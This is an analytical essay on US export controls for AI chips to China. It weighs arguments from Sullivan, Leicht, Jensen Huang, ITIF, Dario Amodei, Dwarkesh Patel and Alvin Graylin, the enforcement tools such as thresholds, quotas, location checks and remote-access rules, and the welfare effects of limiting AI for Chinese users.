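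Sullivan still defends the doctrine. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he argues that relaxing the chip controls would surrender one of America's most decisive advantages. He denies that the controls drove China to build its own chip industry, saying its leaders had already made that a top priority. He also writes that China concentrates on applying technology throughout its economy, with no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms. If he is right, it is hard to say which uses of AI belong outside the yard. He nevertheless opposes full decoupling, and his examples of harmless trade are agriculture and basic household products.

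### Leicht's case for leaving inference alone

Sullivan accepts narrow aims and opposes selling better chips. Leicht showed in 2025 how the same aims could support selling the H20, though he did not endorse the sale himself. The argument he reconstructed starts from what he saw as a tacit understanding between the United States and China. As he described it, China was angry about the 2022 controls but had come to plan on building frontier models without American training chips. It also believed that Washington would not seriously hinder it from running AI across its economy, and its AI Plus plan relied on that.

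Banning a chip that China buys mainly for inference would break the understanding. Leicht sees no stable middle position between targeting frontier development and targeting economic growth, because the economy will increasingly depend on AI. Beijing would judge the ban by what it implied about future bans.

Leicht then asks who gains from disrupting the status quo. In 2025 America led in frontier models and chip design and was well placed to sell both abroad. The contest also seemed to him mostly commercial, with companies selling AI at market prices and little of the secrecy, sabotage or state control that analysts had feared. China was already doing all it could to spread AI, so if Washington threatened that strategy, China would have to respond in some other way, such as starting a state-run programme, sabotaging American projects, tightening its controls on rare materials or moving sooner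 against Taiwan. Leicht does not predict any one of these, but he argues that a country on course to win should make some concessions to avoid them, and that letting China have inference chips for a few years might be a reasonable one.

The weakest step in Leicht's argument is the claim that this understanding existed. Sullivan was already disputing the phrase "technology blockade" in 2023, and Inskeep reported that during Blinken's visit China accused America of suppressing its economic development. Beijing may not have believed its own public complaints, but Leicht's main evidence for this is the AI Plus plan, and a government that expected a wider blockade might also have hurried to spread AI while it could. His picture of a commercial race is also dated. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreigners' access to two American models overnight, which is the kind of state control he was glad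 to have avoided.

The premise that a winner should keep things as they are also depends on why America is winning. Leicht acknowledges that selling chips erodes the lead if the lead comes from having more chips, as Sullivan believes it does.

Beijing no longer acts as if it badly wants American inference chips. Leicht thought Chinese companies were making a mistake by preferring Nvidia's products, because this delayed adapting Chinese models to Chinese chips, and he noted that the government was trying to correct them. The government has since gone much further. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approves imports of the chips one application at a time and keeps most of each company's licensed allowance outside the mainland. This weakens the claim that only American sales can keep the peace, though Beijing could still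 resent an American ban on chips that it chooses to restrict itself.

Leicht's own objection is that selling H20s to China would free Huawei's chips for export. The United States wants other countries to build on American chips and software. A Chinese alternative would have to use Chinese-made chips, because the United States keeps control over any product that depends on Nvidia. China is unlikely to export many of its chips while its own companies are short of them, and H20s would ease that shortage.

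The objection is strong because it appeals to the Trump administration's own concern, market share, but it has limits. If the shortage is as temporary as Leicht expects, exporting H20s could bring Huawei's foreign sales forward by a few years at most. And as long as Beijing keeps American chips out of the mainland, China is using chips at home that Huawei might otherwise have exported.

### Tools for a narrow policy

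Limiting only frontier training and military use requires rules that separate them from other uses. The oldest such rule is the performance threshold, which bans or requires a license for any chip above a stated speed. Officials can apply it from a specification sheet, but designers can make chips that fall just below it. The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left its arithmetic speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS changed the test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply.

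A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, because more ordinary products cross it each year. Triolo therefore suggests returning to a sliding scale, and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly recommends selling China chips that are highly capable but not the best. But a sliding limit rises with each new generation of Nvidia chips, even if the older ones are still dangerous. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, yet it matches the computing speed of the H100, which the 2022 rules kept out of China.

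A threshold also does not limit how many chips a country buys. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025 would have matched about 190,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.5 million in memory speed. A quota limits the number directly, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 includes one. In practice, officials rationed chips company by company. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received everything they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Even 75,000 chips would make a large training cluster if Alibaba put them in one place. A quota meant to prevent only such clusters would have to limit how many chips a buyer can connect, which American officials cannot inspect in mainland China.

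Customer checks are meant to separate military buyers from civilian ones. Yet Commerce approved 150,000 chips for Tencent more than a year after the Pentagon added the company to its public list of firms it accuses of aiding China's military. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, add that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list in June 2026, after Commerce had approved their purchases. Nvidia, however, says the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

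Smaller buyers are harder to judge. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a licensed buyer. Its listed office near Beijing stood empty, and its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts thought the company might be a front. Checks also depend on how much time officials take over them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

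Location tracking, as in the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler in Shanghai could not pass for a data centre in Malaysia without stealing the chip's secret key. But the test cannot show whose work the chip is doing. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of Nvidia's scandal, served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Every chip used in that way could have been where it was supposed to be.

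Renting out chips gives more control than selling them, because an operator that keeps the machines can meter a tenant's use, notice when thousands of chips start working on one job for weeks, and switch them off. Leicht calls renting an elegant answer to much of the argument over the H20, since China would get inference and Nvidia would get revenue. But he doubts that it would reassure Beijing, which would not want to run its economy on foreign data centres that someone could turn off at any moment. Chinese companies have been more willing to use data centres abroad, and Beijing itself prefers most of their H200s to stay abroad, although the companies own those chips.

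The November 2026 rule on remote access makes this kind of supervision more realistic. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers access through an intermediary, and chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the supplier has to assume the worst about them.

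An American company that sells access to a model keeps even more control, since the customer never controls the chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests regulating who can use models, for which requests and at what scale, alongside limits on training compute and checks on cloud customers, because evading all three is harder than evading one. But customers can collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them. Chinese firms would also have to buy from an American company and trust it to keep serving them. After the June directive, they have good reason to run an open-weight model instead.

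Rules with a narrow aim can still become broad. To stop Chinese firms renting computing power abroad, Washington now regulates data centres all over the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule imposes new licensing requirements on the United Arab Emirates and on many chip designers in countries such as Israel. Each addition is a sensible way to close a gap, but together they look rather like the widening yard that Triolo describes.

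### Can a rule still separate training from inference?

All of these tools rely on some difference between building a model and using one. In Athow and Hale (2026), *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*, the chief executive of Rebellions argues that training and inference need different chips. His company sells inference chips, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the physical point is sound, as the H20 showed with its weak arithmetic and fast memory. However, a limit based on this difference mainly obstructs the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. It does much less against the later stage, which consists largely of inference. Leicht admits this and relies instead on his point about a country that has only H20s, but China has other chips too. In any case, Washington abandoned this distinction in January 2026 by permitting the H200, which is strong at both training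 and inference.

Separating permitted from restricted uses by customer works for a hospital or a bank, which has no AI laboratory, but fails for Tencent, whose chatbot, advertising and model development share one pool of chips. Officials have found one use they can separate, the recommender systems that the November rule exempts, because recommendation software differs from a language model. WilmerHale points out that the exemption leaves out any system that generates new content, so it does not cover a factory's coding agent or a clinic's assistant. Officials cannot separate the uses of a language model in the same way, because the same model can answer patients and write practice problems to train its successor.

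Limiting quantity is more promising. A large training run needs many chips in one place or closely linked, while requests from users are independent and can go to any machine that has room. A rule that capped the size of each cluster but not the total number of chips would therefore mostly restrict training. The November rule has roughly this form, since it counts chips at one site or at linked sites, but its threshold is very low, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export as a low-volume order. With the same round figures as before, 750 chips could serve about six million chatbot users, but only about 60,000 people who give long jobs to agents, which is fewer than many large Chinese companies employ.

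Raising the threshold to 10,000 chips would make room for some 850,000 such people, but also for a good deal of model-building. DeepSeek trained V3, its impressive model of December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Frontier developers now use far larger clusters, so 10,000 chips might not be enough to match them. Even so, the number of chips ordinary businesses need is now close to the number a skilled laboratory needs to train a strong model. The gap is narrowing because agents increase the computing power businesses use, while better training methods reduce the number of chips laboratories need.

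Enforcing a cap on clusters also requires counting the chips. That is easier in Malaysia, where data centres depend on suppliers who must obey American rules, than in Shenzhen, where a company can rearrange its machines after delivery without telling anyone. The most enforceable narrow policy would therefore be to sell few chips into China and rent Chinese firms plenty of computing power abroad. Beijing would have to trust that arrangement, and Washington's record on renting is poor. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the October 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting, and that data centres sprang up across Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 BIS took the position that the practice had always been illegal.

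## The case for selling American chips to China

Jensen Huang sees mostly benefits in selling American chips to China, while supporters of both total and narrow limits see a risk and differ over how much of it to accept. He argues that Chinese engineers who work on Nvidia's chips will keep building for American hardware, and that the models they publish will help sell that hardware in other countries. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when Trump let the H20 back into China and approved the H200, made much the same case. Nvidia has an obvious stake in the argument, since Huang values China's AI market at $50 billion.

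The fullest version of the argument is in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said he had not made up his mind about the sales but would argue against them, and the two debated for more than half an hour.

### Why programmers stay with a chip

An AI chip needs software that turns a model's arithmetic into instructions the chip can carry out quickly, and Nvidia's is called CUDA. A researcher testing a new way for a model to handle long documents has to write small, fast programs for the chip. Many of the pieces already exist for Nvidia's hardware, and other people have tested them so thoroughly that any bug is probably in the researcher's own code. Developers also want their work to run on as many machines as possible, and Huang says that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use. Each developer who chooses Nvidia gives the next one a little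 more reason to do so. Huang compares this with x86 and ARM, the designs behind most personal computers and phones, which rivals have found very hard to displace.

Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he worries about losing them because of the open models they publish. China contributes more of these than any other country, and most are built on Nvidia's chips. But developers can tailor a model to a particular chip, for instance by choosing number formats the chip handles well or splitting the work to match its memory. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. A company in the Middle East or Africa that downloaded such a model would get the best results, with no extra work, by buying Huawei's chips.

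Huang also thinks that bans strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gains revenue and, perhaps more usefully, customers who find the faults in its products. Huang pointed to Huawei's record year and to the Chinese chip companies that have gone public.

Huang argues that America gets very little in return, because China already has enough compute. It has abundant electricity and empty data centres with the power connected. Its factories can make chips at 7 nanometres, several manufacturing generations behind the newest. Huang considers these chips roughly as good as the H100 generation, on which developers trained most of today's models. If each chip is weaker, he argues, China can link more of them together.

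The case for sales does not extend to selling China everything. Huang wants America to get the best chips first and to have more of them than anyone else, and he repeated this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and the statement does not mention the H200. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that two days earlier, in remarks prepared for House members, Huang said more directly that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry.

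### Who pays for the next generation of chips

ITIF, the think tank that wanted to slow China's growth, also opposes broad chip bans. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) argues that each new generation of chips costs so much to develop that American firms can't pay for it from sales at home. If they lose foreign customers, they have less to spend on research, while their Chinese rivals have more. ITIF would keep advanced chips out of China's military systems and focus on restricting the machines that make chips, which it considers much easier to control than the chips themselves.

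Nvidia has had more customers than chips in 2026, which weakens the point about research spending. Huang told Patel that demand exceeded supply, and in November Colette Kress, standing in for him, said that orders for the newest chips were so far ahead of supply that the new rule on renting would not reduce Nvidia's revenue. (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) adds that the investment bank Jefferies had forecast a loss of at least $44 billion the following year.) As long as other buyers will take whatever Nvidia can make, selling to China mostly changes who gets the chips and pays for little extra research. ITIF's argument would matter again if demand elsewhere weakened.

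The claim that bans fund Huawei has a similar weakness. According to James, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says in a leaked transcript from May that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He was speaking to investors, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is roughly right, Huawei can already sell everything it makes, and would lose few sales to Nvidia while the shortage lasts, which Liang reportedly expected to be about three years. Nvidia's return would still hurt Huawei somewhat, because investors and factory-builders look further ahead than that, and a protected home market is a better bet than one shared with Nvidia. But this effect is slower and less certain than Huang suggests.

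### Cars, phones and other people's chips

Patel asked why American chips would keep customers in China when other good American products had not. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones there for years, but Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. Huang replied that a driver can change brands from one day to the next, while switching to a new computing platform takes an enormous amount of time and effort.

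The Apple comparison is harder to dismiss than the Tesla one, because the iPhone, like Nvidia's chips, has a great deal of software written for it. Android, Google's operating system, is the example from phones that best supports Huang, if any does. Most Chinese phone makers came to rely on it, and Huawei turned to a system of its own after American sanctions cut it off from Google's services in 2019. But Chinese companies still took over the phone hardware, and Nvidia's business is also hardware.

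Patel also pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and that arguably two of the three best model families in the world had been trained on Google's. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work, and that a buyer in a poorer country will want a model that runs well out of the box. Both are right, because the cost of the engineers needed to switch keeps customers on a chip. A laboratory with hundreds of specialists can afford them, but a regional bank probably can't. China's biggest customers are Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which can afford to switch.

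How hard it is to switch from Nvidia also depends on what the chip is for. James reports that DeepSeek tried repeatedly to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, but that it uses Huawei's chips for inference. Inference is easier to move because engineers only have to make one fixed set of calculations run well. In training, they change the calculations constantly and need thousands of chips to work together for weeks without trouble. So the lock-in that Huang describes looks real for training but much weaker for inference, which undercuts it as a reason to sell China chips for ordinary economic use.

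Huang's fear about exports has another weakness. Because the Chinese models are open, Nvidia's engineers can adapt a model designed for Huawei's chips to run well on Nvidia's, and they have every reason to. Patel said he trusted them to manage it. Huang replied that AI involves more than that kind of tuning, but added, "we're going to do our best".

Patel also doubted that Huawei could compete abroad with 7-nanometre chips once Nvidia had moved on to 1.6. Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people think. Between two generations of Nvidia chips three years apart, he said, better transistors had brought an improvement of about 75%, while performance had risen 50-fold, mostly through better design and software. That is a good reason not to dismiss Huawei, but it is also a reason to expect Nvidia to stay ahead, because Nvidia can keep improving its designs and has better factories.

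### "How can both of those things be true?"

Huang said that Chinese customers would choose Nvidia because its chips were better, and also that China would do just as well without them. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang replied that they were consistent because customers with no better choice would use whatever was available.

The two claims are compatible if the dangerous uses of AI need only a modest amount of compute, which China already has, while its businesses want more and better chips. Huang argued something like this when he said that Anthropic had trained Mythos, the model whose hacking ability worried Patel, on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute. But Patel's argument was that every additional chip helps, not that there was a threshold. He said that a country with more compute reaches a given ability sooner and can run more copies of the result, and that a million automated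 hackers are worse than a thousand. Huang called his comparison of chips with enriched uranium "lousy", but eventually accepted the simpler point that more chips help. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?"

This position is easier to defend than the claim that China has enough, because its supporters accept that there is a downside and argue that the benefits are larger. The claim that China has enough is hard to believe. In the same interview Huang said that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world, which is surely an exaggeration but hardly suggests that China has plenty. Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile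 up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

### What happened when Washington said yes

The H200 decision came close to testing Huang's theory. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials had come to accept a version of it, in which controlled sales might slow China's drive for its own chips while newer Nvidia designs stayed out of reach. If they were right, Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers and put off moving to Huawei.

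The companies seemed willing to buy. In January China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, and by May Washington had cleared about ten buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* recounts that the companies then pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. At that point Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

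ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries that summer, about 10,000 H200s each. By November several large internet companies had received about the same number, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Hong Kong doesn't have the data-centre capacity to run the 600,000 or so that Beijing has held there. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* puts the city's total data-centre capacity at about 581 megawatts and the draw of an eight-chip H200 server at roughly 10 kilowatts, so the stockpile alone would need about 750 megawatts. The data centres meant to relieve the shortage are not due until 2029. Nvidia itself ended the trial in November, when it stopped shipping.

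Beijing held back partly because it does not want to depend more on American technology, and keeping H200s out leaves more customers for Chinese chipmakers. In December 2025 its officials were already considering whether to let companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. Beijing also says it distrusts the hardware. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and the authorities have barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Washington increased this distrust by requiring each H200 to pass through the United States for testing, because Chinese officials reportedly fear that somebody could tamper with the chips on the way.

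### What Beijing's refusal does to the platform argument

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, assumes that Chinese programmers decide which chips they use. They still seem to prefer Nvidia's, but their government can overrule them, and it wants to avoid depending on an American platform. If Huang persuades Beijing that sales will keep China dependent, he gives it a stronger reason to refuse the chips.

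Huang would say that American policy caused this. By his account, Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, even though China already wanted to make its own chips. According to ITIF, the state put 139 billion yuan into a chip fund in 2014 and 204 billion into another in 2019, well before the first AI controls, and Chinese companies still kept buying Nvidia's products. The controls of October 2022 gave those companies good reason to want a supplier that American officials could not cut off, and Washington gave them more when it banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months. So the H200 trial probably came too late to show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted sales. Huang told Patel that the shift had "already happened", though he thought it was not too late to recover. The trial better shows what allowing sales achieves now, which so far is very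 little.

Nvidia still held 34% of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%, according to data from the research firm IDC that Baptista and Pan cite in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huang overstated the decline when he told investors that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. IDC did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips. Shipments of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia makes, fell by 26%. Shipments of other AI chips, including those designed specifically for inference, rose by nearly 80% and overtook those of graphics processors. Four Chinese companies supplied 95% of these other chips.

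Beijing seems to want Chinese companies to train AI models on Nvidia's chips and run them on Chinese ones. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference, according to reporting cited by CNA. This split is nearly the worst one for Washington. America would help China build better models by supplying the training chips that even supporters of a narrow policy want to withhold, while Huawei would supply the chips that run those models. The split also wouldn't protect Nvidia's platform, because a laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips and serves its customers on Huawei's has to adapt its models to Huawei's anyway, and can publish them in that form.

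Chinese developers also seem to remain locked in to Nvidia for training even without legal sales. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. Their developers appear to have gone to some trouble to stay with Nvidia. That supports Huang's account of how hard it is for users to leave Nvidia's software, but it weakens his claim that America must sell to China to keep them.

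His best remaining evidence may be Chinese orders for a less powerful product than the H200. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. The cards are weak enough to comply with the American limits. If Beijing lets them in, many Chinese programmers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, quite possibly including software for inference.

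## The case for putting the benefits to people everywhere first

Huang, Leicht and the former Biden officials disagree about which chips to sell, but they all argue mainly from US interests. Another way to judge a limit on China's use of AI is by its effect on everyone, counting a patient in Henan as much as one in Ohio. China has 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of humanity. A policy that kept AI out of Chinese clinics and workplaces could do more harm than good even if it worked as planned.

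### What a limit might take away

AI could improve ordinary lives in ways unrelated to rivalry between states. A county hospital without a specialist could get scans read well, a village school could give each pupil a patient tutor, and a small factory could waste less and pay its workers more. Economists disagree widely about the size of these gains, but even modest gains across so many people would add up to a lot. Adding 1% to China's national income of close to $20 trillion would be worth nearly $200 billion a year.

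People outside China would also benefit from its use of AI. Trade usually makes both countries richer, because each can concentrate on what it does best and buy the rest. Knowledge crosses borders even more easily than goods. A drug that a Shanghai laboratory discovers with AI can treat patients in Chicago, and DeepSeek's published methods for running models cheaply are already available to American firms. Limiting China's use of AI would therefore prevent some wealth from being created, rather than simply moving it from China to America.

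The main precedent is America's decision to trade with China from the 1970s onwards. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how presidents from Nixon to Obama drew China into the world economy on the assumption that it would become more liberal at home. George W. Bush, campaigning in 2000, said China was "most free where it is most in contact with the world economy". China did not become liberal, and the Communist Party still rules alone. But by the World Bank's count, the number of Chinese people in extreme poverty fell by close to 800 million in four decades, so someone who judges policies by human welfare can call engagement a success despite its political failure.

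Engagement's share of the credit is less clear. The early gains came largely from China's decision to let farm families sell their surplus, which required nothing from the United States. Foreign customers, investment and machinery mattered more later, when factories drew hundreds of millions of people off the land. Without that foreign trade and investment, poverty would probably still have fallen, but much more slowly.

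### Patel's challenge to Amodei

Patel put this case to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 podcast interview. He asked why America and China shouldn't both have "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of a model as able as a Nobel Prize winner. Patel was playing devil's advocate, and two months later he pressed the opposite case on Huang.

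Amodei saw two dangers. If the technology favours attack, either country could destroy the other. And if nobody knows whose AI would win a fight, each government might think it has a 90% chance of winning, which would make a fight much more likely.

Patel objected that this was "a fully general argument against the diffusion of AI technology". The dangers would arise between any two countries with powerful AI, so the same reasoning would justify keeping it from India or France. Amodei replied that AI would spread eventually. His narrower worry was that a government already building a high-tech authoritarian state could use AI to oppress its people, and might then be very hard to displace. He said his concern was with governments and that people everywhere should benefit.

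That still leaves many countries. Washington has approved sales of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both ruled by monarchs. Later in the interview Amodei said it would be great to build data centres in Africa, as long as China did not own them, though many African governments are authoritarian too. His views are consistent if the danger comes from a government that is both authoritarian and strong enough to challenge the United States. That condition singles out China and perhaps Russia, which largely answers the objection that his argument is too general. But China's size, which makes it a formidable rival, also means that a limit would hurt an enormous number of people, so the danger must be correspondingly serious to justify one.

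Patel thought engagement with China had been right, because more than a billion people became much better off and it wasn't clear that shunning the country would have ended authoritarian rule there. North Korea is poor and isolated and still a dictatorship. He said one could imagine it having an AI much worse than everybody else's but good enough to keep its rulers in power. If controlling a population takes few chips, a chip shortage will hurt hospitals and businesses long before it weakens the police.

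### Cures without data centres

Amodei suggested a middle course in which America could sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers, but not the chips, the data centres or the AI industry itself. This works well for medicine because, although finding a drug may take a vast amount of computing power, a factory can then make it cheaply, and a Chinese patient gets the whole benefit by taking the pills. Amodei expects AI to speed up drug discovery so much that regulators will struggle to keep pace. If he is right, access to the medicines could matter more to many Chinese families than access to chips.

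Most of the other gains come from services rather than products that can be shipped. An AI tutor or a clinic's AI assistant needs computing power for every answer, so without enough chips in China, users there must rely on a service abroad or go without.

China would also have to earn the money to pay for the cures. Engagement made it richer because foreign companies brought machinery and know-how that let Chinese workers produce and earn more. Patel pointed out that poor countries have generally caught up by combining underused labour with foreign capital and knowledge, and that this method fails if labour no longer limits production. Computing power would then be a large part of the capital a country needs. Phenomenal World raises a related doubt about poorer countries that lease foreign AI platforms, since leasing teaches them little about building their own. Selling China only the cures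 would be rather like selling it finished goods in 1980 while refusing to sell it machine tools, and Patel was not defending that kind of engagement.

### Whose growth comes easily

Patel said Americans would also lose something if the United States withheld chips, because the two countries could use their data centres for different things and trade the results. Amodei answered that growth would soon come "very easily" if people could build these powerful models. He said sharing the wealth and protecting political freedom would remain hard, so policy should concentrate on those.

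But growth will come easily only to countries that have the models and enough computing power to run them, and a limit would withhold the computing power from China. Even in America growth will take effort. In the same interview, Amodei said large companies adopt AI more slowly than start-ups because they have to pass legal reviews, change permissions and rewrite old software. Leaving a sixth of humanity with less AI also raises the question of how benefits are shared, which he had just listed among the hard problems.

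His reply is stronger as a point about how long each harm would last. If a limit delayed China's gains by three years, after which they arrived in full, the loss would be serious, and fatal for some patients, but temporary. If having AI during those three years instead let the government entrench itself for good, the loss of freedom could last for generations. On these assumptions, someone who cared only about the Chinese people might accept the delay. However, the limit would have to prevent the entrenchment, and Patel's North Korean example is a reason to doubt that it would. Amodei gave no evidence that fewer chips would leave Chinese people any freer.

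He did wonder whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have an AI model that defended them against surveillance, and whether the technology might weaken dictatorships from within. He admitted that people had hoped for the same from the internet and social media, and had been wrong. But if the idea has any merit, ordinary Chinese people would need plenty of inference, which a general limit would make scarce.

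### A stronger hand

Amodei accepts that authoritarian governments will eventually get powerful AI. He wants democracies to be ahead when countries settle the rules for using it, because "the initial conditions matter". He expects one or a few critical moments when AI gives some country a large military advantage, such as the ability to break into any computer system. Governments would then bargain, openly or tacitly, over a new order.

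Patel doubted that such a moment would come. In an interview with Amodei three years earlier, he had assumed a turning point was two or three years away, but AI had just kept improving and spreading. He also thought it was hard to predict who would gain, since the internet had favoured authoritarian governments more than people expected.

If Amodei is right, a limit need only be temporary, which makes it easier to defend on welfare grounds. But if Chinese families are to give up years of benefits so that democracies can negotiate from strength, the limit's supporters should say what they are bargaining for, including how those families would get the benefits back. Amodei named no such terms in 2026. His examples also fit a narrower policy aimed at frontier models, since dominance in hacking would come from those. Keeping AI out of Chinese offices would strengthen the democracies' position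 only if the chips there could be used for hacking instead, or if a weaker economy made Beijing easier to bargain with.

Beijing may also suspect that its own survival is at stake. Patel quoted a line from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* about the idea that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Amodei said he had been exploring that view, not necessarily endorsing it, and that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to act in destabilizing ways.

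### What Amodei offered in 2025

A year earlier, in February 2025, Amodei had been more generous. Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked him how he reconciled export controls with his hopes for human flourishing when one-sixth of humanity lives in China. Amodei said that American companies could keep their models and rent Chinese users very large amounts of time on them, for work such as finding cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently. He said this "should happen," with the companies refusing requests about hydrogen bombs or locating nuclear submarines.

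He told Schneider that Washington should ban the H20 because inference had become part of building models. He said it should not ban gaming consoles, because that would be too great an economic burden for a targeted measure. He thought America's lead could last two years at most. The United States might spend six months of it making its own models safe, then negotiate an arrangement that would eventually give everyone all the uses of AI.

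Amodei's 2025 offer would give China much more than his later one to Patel. A Chinese laboratory could use an American model to look for its own drugs, and a Chinese power company could use one to improve its own grid. Under the later proposal, China would buy what other people had discovered. Amodei never withdrew the first offer, and may just have used a different example. But Anthropic did not sell Claude in China at the time, and in September 2025 it also barred companies elsewhere from using Claude if Chinese companies owned a majority of them.

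An American company has reason to hesitate before offering its models to Chinese users, since Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers. The offer also conflicts with any ceiling on China's total computing power, because work done abroad frees chips in China. Anyone who wants such a ceiling therefore has to oppose the trade that Amodei said should happen. Someone who wants only to slow frontier models and keep AI from the army can accept most of that trade, which would preserve more of the welfare gains than anything else he has suggested.

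### Graylin's case for cooperation

Alvin Graylin argues that Washington has misunderstood the contest and that both countries would gain from working together. He has worked in technology between the two countries for more than 35 years, including in senior posts at Intel, IBM and HTC, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Alvin W. Graylin*. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he denies that there is a finish line beyond which the leader stays ahead for good. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted four years. By his account, the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, though Anthropic puts the gap at several months or more.

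Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that no nation can keep the gains from AI to itself, because cheap and open models spread them. If they are right, America would give up trade with China and get little in return by limiting China's use of AI. But the same claim weakens the humanitarian objection to a limit, since Chinese people would receive many of the gains whatever Washington did. Graylin notes that small versions of Alibaba's Qwen can run on an iPhone without a data centre. A limit would mainly affect more demanding uses, such as agents working through long jobs.

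Graylin thinks American strategists see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. He prefers to see it as a stag hunt. Two hunters together can catch a stag that feeds both for a month. Either can catch enough hares alone to eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each does best by cooperating, provided he trusts the other to join him. In Graylin's version, America is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China catches hares by spreading AI through its industry. He would have both countries hunt hares for now and go after the stag together later.

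The stag hunt comparison assumes that America needs China's cooperation, which is the point in dispute. One hunter cannot kill the stag alone, but people who want America to win the race believe it can build superintelligence without China's help. America is also already earning money from AI. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Graylin accepts that military competition is a prisoner's dilemma, but a repeated one, and recommends cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. That works only if each side can see what the other has done. Graylin says they can, but American officials have no way to check how a company in Shenzhen uses its chips.

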